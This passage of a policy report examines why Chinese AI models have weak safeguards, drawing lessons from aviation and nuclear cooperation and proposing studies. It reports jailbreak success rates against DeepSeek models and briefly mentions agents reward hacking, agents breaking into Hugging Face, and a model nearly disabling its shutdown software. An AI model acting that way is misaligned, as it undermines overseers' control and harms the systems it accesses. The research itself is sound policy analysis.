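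His account also shows that information about a danger can create an incentive. When he raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in China. Several visits and workshops, with evidence from the September 11 attacks and from poorly guarded material in Kazakhstan, eventually persuaded them to do more, and the Olympics then gave them a deadline.

### When will a country share with its rival?

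Ding has also studied when countries share nuclear safety and security technology with their rivals. He argues that being willing to cooperate is not enough, because some technologies are much harder to share than others.

His argument depends on tacit knowledge. A country can share a simple safeguard by explaining the idea, but a complex one may be so tightly built into a weapon that specialists from both sides have to work on it together. They will almost unavoidably reveal something about how their weapons work or where they are weak, so each side has to trust the other not to exploit what it learns. Scientists who have worked together for years are more likely to have that trust.

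Permissive action links are electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because Americans were safer if the Soviets had control of their own weapons. But when Chinese specialists asked for help with the locks in the early 1980s, American officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had passed on the request, thought the refusal was very short-sighted. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had got help from Russia instead, in which case the refusal at most delayed the locks.

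The American officials had reason to be cautious, though. Hecker writes that Chinese scientists cared more about how American laboratories worked than about specific secrets, and that China's weapons laboratory later appears to have modelled itself on them. Friendly contact can therefore pass on practical knowledge that makes a rival stronger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson from the locks, warning that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. It suggests that it may be safer to stick to subjects such as incident reporting.

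### Did knowledge work without an incentive?

| | Know-how missing | Incentive present | What foreigners provided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Skills of pilots, mechanics and inspectors; modern rules | Public crashes, fear of losing US routes, a regulator whose job depended on results | Training, simulators, help with rules | Accident rate fell about tenfold by 2007 |
| Nuclear power | How to build, run and regulate large reactors | Chernobyl, fear in Hong Kong, later Fukushima | French reactors and training, reviews, regulatory advice | A modern regulator and no publicly known disaster |
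| Civilian nuclear security | How to measure, track and guard material | Treaty duties, the Olympics, a new concern about terrorism | Training, demonstrations, help with the Beijing centre | Much better practice, according to Hecker |
| Security at weapons sites | Much the same, plus safer weapon designs | Scientists' interest, but little outside pressure | Some exchanges before 1999 | Unclear |

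None of these cases clearly shows know-how improving safety where its recipients had no reason to use it. The closest test is Chinese aviation between 1986 and mid-1994, when the FAA was training Chinese specialists in airworthiness and air traffic control but airlines could still profit from flying tired crews. The number of deaths rose over that period. In 1997, a joint review found that the CAAC met international standards for safety oversight but still warned that the regulator needed more resources to keep up with growth.

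This is an imperfect test because the early training reached few pilots, and the accident record might have been even worse without it. The CAAC's earlier punishments also show that pressure alone didn't work. Airlines needed both training and pressure, and foreign help seems to have been most effective once the government was ready to slow the industry's growth for safety. The government is still willing to do this. Its safety rules now limit how many flights airports may handle, and an expert quoted by Nunlist thinks the standards may even be too high.

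The cases are also a biased sample. People remember the CAAC because it succeeded, and Ding began his research because China's record in aviation and nuclear power surprised him. When Pasztor wrote in 2007, a scandal over Chinese exports of lead-painted toys and tainted food showed that Chinese regulators had not succeeded in every industry.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

An airline can't hide a crash, and investigators can usually find its cause. If someone uses a downloaded Chinese model to plan an attack, the victims may never learn which one. Even when investigators identify the model, as CrowdStrike did with the hackers who used DeepSeek's, the developer doesn't lose an aircraft or face hundreds of grieving families, as an airline would. Chinese AI developers therefore have much less reason to improve safety than Chinese airlines had in 1994.

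Ding told Schmidt Sciences that new safety rules in other industries have usually followed a severe loss of life, and that AI had caused nothing comparable, so people had no concrete accident to prepare for. He said this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave companies a concrete incident to prepare for but killed nobody.

Foreign governments also have less control over Chinese models than they had over Chinese airlines. Chinese airlines wanted to land in the United States and needed permission to do so, which the FAA could threaten to take away. But anyone can download an open-weight model without asking a regulator. A government could still require models to pass a safety test before its agencies or critical industries used them. Unlike the existing bans on DeepSeek, this would give developers a reason to improve, similar to the one Chinese airlines had.

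Boeing helped because it sold aircraft to China. About a quarter of the jets it produced in 2018 went there, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese developers and have much less to gain from their success. Foreign companies that build products on Chinese models may be the closest equivalent to Boeing. They would suffer if the models failed, but they too have more reason to worry about agent hijacking than about biological misuse.

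A shared reputation could still give American laboratories a reason to help, since a serious accident with a Chinese model might lead governments to restrict AI everywhere. Confidential comparisons like those nuclear operators make might also suit Chinese AI companies that fear bad publicity. But competition is an obstacle, because AI companies compete for the same customers, which nuclear plants in different countries rarely do.

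China needed years of training and advice to put aviation rules like the FAA's into practice, even though the FAA's rules were public. Chinese AI developers may also need help with safety methods, even though many of those methods are public. The comparison with aviation works better skill by skill. Testing a model against known jailbreaks is more like following a maintenance checklist, which a careful company can do on its own. Biological testing is closer to Ding's complex safeguards, because specialists would have to work together and might reveal dangerous information in the process.

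AI developers can find weaknesses by attacking their own models instead of waiting for accidents, which gives them one advantage over aviation. A regulator with the CAAC's powers could require such tests before a release, much as the CAAC threatened to stop new aircraft from arriving. China already requires something similar for political content.

Chinese AI today resembles Chinese aviation before the 1994 crackdown more than after it. The industry is growing quickly, some foreign know-how has arrived, and the authorities don't yet insist that developers use it against the worst dangers. Sharing more know-how now would probably have a limited immediate effect, but it might help later. When China became serious about air safety, the FAA had already been working with Chinese officials for years and had an office in Beijing. RAND similarly concludes from the nuclear locks that contact between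 experts can be critical to later cooperation. This favours keeping up regular contact on AI even while most Chinese developers have weak reasons to act on what they learn.

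## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Struppek and colleagues got DeepSeek's V4 Pro to answer nearly every harmful request once they attacked it. That result could occur because the company didn't know how to protect its model, saw no reason to, or had no chips to spare. Much of the public evidence on Chinese developers likewise fits all three explanations.

An observation helps to choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the others. For each explanation, the table gives the result to expect at a company where it is the main cause.

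| Evidence | Missing know-how | Weak incentives | Scarce computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between a method's publication and its use | Longest for methods that take experience | Longest for methods that protect strangers rather than customers | Longest for methods that use many chips |
| Safety before and after a new binding test | Slow, patchy improvement, with some companies failing at first | Quick improvement on what the test covers, little elsewhere | Quick improvement where the fix is cheap, slower releases where it isn't |
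| The service compared with the bare weights | Both give in to skilled attacks | The service is much safer, if the company answers only for the service | The weights are nearly as safe as the service, because refusal training is cheap and filters may not be |
| Safeguards that failed | Serious attempts with beginners' mistakes | Few attempts, or token ones that nobody tested | Sound designs that the company cut back |
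| Hiring and budgets | Safety vacancies that stay open, recruiting abroad | Few safety posts | Safety staff who can't get chips |
| When computing power becomes plentiful | Little change | The new chips go into better models | More tests and filters within a release or two |

A long average lag would fit all three columns, so the first row depends on which methods arrive late.

Failed safeguards are the hardest to interpret from outside. A company whose only protection for its agents is an instruction to behave safely may be inexperienced, or may just want to show that it has a safeguard. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that such instructions gave only superficial protection when agents drifted into reward hacking or unsafe tool use, but a plain instruction nearly stopped DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash from disabling its shutdown software. It would help to know whether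 the company measured the instruction's effect, and what it did if the effect was small.

### DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek has published figures that are directly relevant to the third row. The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a two-step filter. A keyword list flags suspicious user queries, and the V3 model then checks those conversations against eleven rules. The rules cover weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, as well as local policies. The service can withdraw an answer that breaks a rule.

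DeepSeek tested the models with 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

| Share of unsafe answers | Plain questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
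| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |

The two American models ran with whatever filters their developers used. DeepSeek's filter removed about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks, which made its service look safer than either American one. Without that filter, the downloadable model was far more dangerous than both.

That pattern fits weak incentives best. Chinese regulation applies to the service rather than the model, as The Cognitive Revolution notes, so DeepSeek had a legal reason to protect its own service and much less reason to protect the copies. It advised other companies hosting R1 to add a similar filter, but it couldn't make them do so. Scarce computing power fits badly, because DeepSeek could afford to run the filter. (Checking only the flagged conversations presumably kept the cost down.)

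Lack of know-how remains a possible explanation, since training a reasoning model to resist attacks is harder than writing a filter. Attacks succeeded more than twice as often against R1 as against V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Training R1 to reason may have weakened its resistance, and DeepSeek may not have known how to prevent that.

These are also DeepSeek's own figures, and an OpenAI model judged the answers. Struppek and colleagues later obtained their 98–100% results through DeepSeek's official service for developers. Either the filter doesn't cover that service or their attacks got past it. An outsider could help determine which in a week by sending the same requests to the chatbot, the developer service and a downloaded copy.

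### Jobs, money and chips

Job advertisements are one of the few public signs of what a company is trying to do. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance. On average, the Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at leading American laboratories. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 if advertisements that don't give a number are excluded. This suggests that Chinese companies hire fewer people who learned their skills elsewhere and could bring tacit knowledge with them. But the figures cover all technical jobs, not just safety roles, and the same young staff have built very capable models.

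Wu and colleagues didn't report how many of the advertised jobs involved safety. Researchers could collect the advertisements every month, count those whose duties include safety testing or training, and record how long each stays up. Safety jobs that stay open for months would suggest a shortage of skilled people, while a company that advertises none probably isn't trying to hire for them. But DeepSeek had only 47 advertisements in total, so finding no safety jobs there would be weak evidence.

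A count of safety staff should go by duties rather than titles. For example, counting everyone in ByteDance's "AI data and safety" department would badly overstate the company's safety effort, because most of the work TechNode listed was preparing data.

Changes in funding and chip supply could also help tell the explanations apart. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of technology news, lists a DeepSeek funding round of 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), including 30 billion from large institutional investors, among them the Chinese government. If DeepSeek's safeguards were weak for lack of money, they should improve over the next few releases. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control, so the new shareholders can't outvote him if they want more spent on safety.

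The chip test, which would compare companies that received H200 chips with companies that didn't, is harder to interpret. Nvidia delivered few H200s before it stopped, and ETO's digest includes a report that large Chinese companies were also buying export-controlled B300 chips directly. Nobody outside these companies knows how much their supply changed.

### Why a low score proves little

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation $H_i$ after an observation $E$:

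$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

If the three explanations start out equally likely, and a low safety score has a 90% chance of appearing under each, then each still has a one-in-three probability after a low score. A worse score, or a fifth bad one, doesn't change these probabilities either if it is equally likely under all three.

The next two observations do favour one explanation. In observation A, a jailbreak that was already public for a company's previous model also works on its new one. In observation B, the company launches the new model with a long technical report that contains no safety results. All the probabilities below are made up for illustration.

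| | Missing know-how | Weak incentives | Scarce computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability after A | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of B, if independent of A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Probability after A and B, if independent** | **17%** | **67%** | **17%** |
| Chance of B given A, if they share a cause | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
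| **Probability after A and B, if they share a cause** | **22%** | **56%** | **22%** |

The shared cause might be a rushed launch, since a team racing to release before a competitor may skip both the jailbreak check and the safety chapter. Once we know about the jailbreak, we should already suspect a rush, which makes the missing chapter more likely under every explanation. The missing chapter then raises the probability of weak incentives from 50% to 56% instead of 67%. If the rush made the missing chapter equally likely under all three explanations, the probability would stay at 50%.

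Real evidence about these companies overlaps in the same way. Several of the poor results are for successive DeepSeek models, which probably had similar safety training, so they count for less than the same number of results from unrelated companies. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) quotes two journalists who toured Chinese laboratories in May 2026 and heard from "basically every AI researcher" that their companies lacked computing power. The shortage is real, but the researchers all work under the same export controls and would all benefit from looser ones, so twenty such complaints are little better as evidence about safety than two or three.

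More than one explanation can also apply to the same company, although the example presents them as alternatives. The example works best when applied to one company and one skill at a time.

### Study one: when do safety methods reach Chinese models?

A small team could build a dated record of safety methods from public documents in a few months. The team would pick about a dozen methods with clear publication dates. Before looking at any company, it would score each method on the experience and chips it requires and on whether it mainly protects customers or other people. For example, defences against agent hijacking mainly protect customers, while testing copies of a model deliberately retrained for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, mainly protects other people.

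Any measure of delay should start from the date a method first appears online. Conference dates are too late. Interconnected (2026) reports that more than one laboratory said looking for ideas at conferences had become a waste of time.

The team would then gather every technical report and model card that the eight main developers have published since 2024, in Chinese and English. Two readers, working separately, would record whether each document mentions a method, says the developer used it, or gives a result. A simple model of the monthly chance $h$ that a developer adopts a method it hasn't yet used is

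$$h = h_0\, e^{-(ax + bz + cg)}$$

where $x$ is the experience the method takes, $z$ is 1 if it mainly protects strangers and 0 if not, and $g$ is the computing power it uses. A large $a$ would point to missing know-how, a large $b$ to weak incentives and a large $c$ to scarce chips. Methods that a company hasn't adopted must stay in the data as still waiting, or the lags will look too short. Z.ai, for example, didn't say whether it would test altered copies of GLM-5.3, so that entry would stay open.

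The team should also measure how long companies take to adopt a dozen methods for making models more capable, matched in difficulty to the safety methods. If a company adopts the capability methods in three months but the safety methods in two years, its engineers can clearly read and apply foreign papers. Repeating this for Meta, Mistral and xAI would show how much of the delay is specific to China.

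Twelve methods and eight developers give only 96 pairs, and many probably have no recorded adoption yet, so the estimates would be rough. The record would also miss methods that companies use but don't mention. SemiAnalysis came closest to this study, but it counted published safety results rather than methods. Many of the dates would come from back issues of Concordia's newsletter, in which Wagner and Lindblad have covered GLM-5.3's staged release and Kimi's limits on cyberattacks.

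### Study two: did a binding standard change the models?

Researchers can run a fair before-and-after test on open-weight models years later, because the old models are still available and their developers can't have changed the downloaded copies. They could compare successive models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai released before and after two dates: February 2024, when TC260 published its filing tests, and November 2025, when the national standard took effect. The earlier date may matter more, since companies already had to prepare for the tests then.

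Each model would face two sets of requests, one on subjects that the standard covers and one on cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would get each request both plainly and with the same few jailbreaks, because recent models refuse nearly all plain requests and have little room to improve. If $C$ is the share of safe answers on covered subjects, $U$ the share on the others, and 0 and 1 mean before and after, the effect of the standard is roughly

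$$D = (C_1 - C_0) - (U_1 - U_0)$$

Suppose safe answers on covered subjects rise from 70% to 88%, while those on other subjects rise from 60% to 64%. Then $D$, the difference between the two rises, is 14 points. If Meta's and Mistral's open models show a $D$ of 3 points over the same period, the standard might explain the remaining 11 points, which would favour weak incentives. If answers on covered subjects hardly improved even though companies had to pass, missing know-how or lax enforcement would look more likely. Longer gaps between releases after the date would be a sign of scarce chips.

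Companies see drafts of a standard long before it takes effect, so the researcher should leave out models released in between.

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its voluntary safety benchmark that added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. If models improved as much on those subjects afterwards as they did on subjects in the binding standard, public attention or information was enough to improve them without a requirement.

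Much of the material already exists. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) presents a test based on the risk categories in the 2024 document and applies it to R1 and V3. Yang and colleagues have published all their prompts and answers, with software for running seven automated judges. All seven judges missed more unsafe answers under two kinds of attack, so people would still have to check a sample. Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass platform, which Asia Society describes as built for reproducible comparisons between generations of models, could host the work.

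The existing tests don't show change over time. The one built on the 2024 document covers two DeepSeek models released within about a month of each other, and the CAICT ratings from July 2025 that ChinAI reported cover three companies at one date. Running the DeepSeek test again on V3.2 and V4 Pro would be an easy way to start tracking change.

### Study three: who accepts a finished safeguard?

A university could approximate the free-method test by offering developers an efficient filter or a set of training examples that makes refusals harder to bypass. It would first have to show, on a full-size Chinese model, that the safeguard resists jailbreaks without making the model worse at ordinary work.

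Every company would get the code, data and instructions. Some, chosen at random, would also get an engineer for six weeks, others would get enough chip time to install and run the safeguard, and others would be promised a public certificate if an independent test confirmed that it worked. A few companies should get both the engineer and the chip time. Higher uptake among companies offered the engineer would point to missing know-how. Higher uptake among those offered chip time would point to scarce computing power, and higher uptake among those offered the certificate would point to weak incentives.

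Eight developers are too few to divide this way. But Wu and colleagues note that Chinese companies outside the AI industry often build good models of their own. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has one with 560 billion parameters. By including these companies and the cloud services that host open models, a university might find 30 or 40 recipients.

To measure uptake, the university would record whether each company tried the safeguard, whether it mentioned the safeguard in its next two releases, and whether those models resisted the attacks the safeguard was supposed to stop. Replies and polite meetings shouldn't count. The university should also ask companies that declined why they did, and publish the results without names so that they have less to fear from answering.

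A company's refusal of the full package of code, an engineer and chip time would be unusually informative. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a company with weak incentives would refuse it 70% of the time, and a company with either of the other problems only 10% of the time. If the three explanations start out equally likely, one refusal would raise the probability of weak incentives to $0.7/0.9$, or 78%, which is a larger increase than the old jailbreak and the missing safety results produced together.

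It matters who provides the code, since a Chinese company might reject American code out of distrust. The law could also be an obstacle, because Z.ai is on the US Entity List. The list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but according to AI Frontiers, its exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. A Chinese or Singaporean university would be a better provider, with legal advice if any of the material came from the United States.

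Something like an offer of a repair has already happened once. In March 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) described safety-enhanced versions of the whole R1 family, including the full 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek released R1-0528 about two months later, and CAISI's jailbreak still worked on it almost every time. This doesn't show that DeepSeek rejected a working repair, because two months is a short time, DeepSeek may not have seen the work, and the enhanced model might have failed the same attack. The case would be much more useful as evidence if someone tried that jailbreak on both versions and checked that the enhanced one is still good at mathematics and coding.

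### What only insiders know

None of these studies can show why a company launched a particular model. The important facts are in its internal test results and launch meeting records: whether anyone tested for biological misuse, what they found, who saw the results, and whether a manager rejected a proposed fix. Some of the comparison scores in DeepSeek's published safety report, for example, date from April 2025, three months after R1's release, so readers can't tell from the report what DeepSeek knew at launch.

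Interviews can provide some of this evidence. The podcaster Nathan Labenz spoke to researchers and company leaders in China after agreeing not to name them or their employers. He came away with an explanation for missing safety frameworks that outsiders could easily overlook. People on both sides may regard setting standards as the government's job and think a company would be overstepping if it published its own. But nobody can check anonymous accounts, and people who agree to talk to a visiting American about safety probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

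An interviewer would learn more by asking about particular decisions than about attitudes. They could ask when a test result last delayed a launch, what happened to the last request for chips to run a safety test, and whether the safety team would rather have two more specialists, a thousand more chips or an extra month before launch. Engineers, product managers and the people who allocate chips should answer separately, and former employees may be franker than current ones.

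An auditor with access to a company's records could check the answers. Dated test logs would show whether the company knew of a weakness before release. Chip schedules would show whether it gave computing time to training instead of safety tests, and old job offers would show whether it looked for a biologist and couldn't find one. The auditor would need to publish only a few yes-or-no findings, such as whether the company tested for biological misuse before launch and whether the result changed anything.

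It is hard to find an auditor both sides trust, for the same reasons that companies are wary of showing unreleased models to Shanghai AI Laboratory or an American agency. Several people at the 2026 World AI Conference told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Creating one could take years. Chinese regulators could act much sooner, because they are in touch with the companies weekly and sometimes daily, according to Labenz.

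Companies with good records would be the first to agree to a voluntary audit, so early results would make the industry look better than it is. An auditor could reduce this bias by getting a group of companies to agree in advance and then randomly choosing which of their releases to examine.
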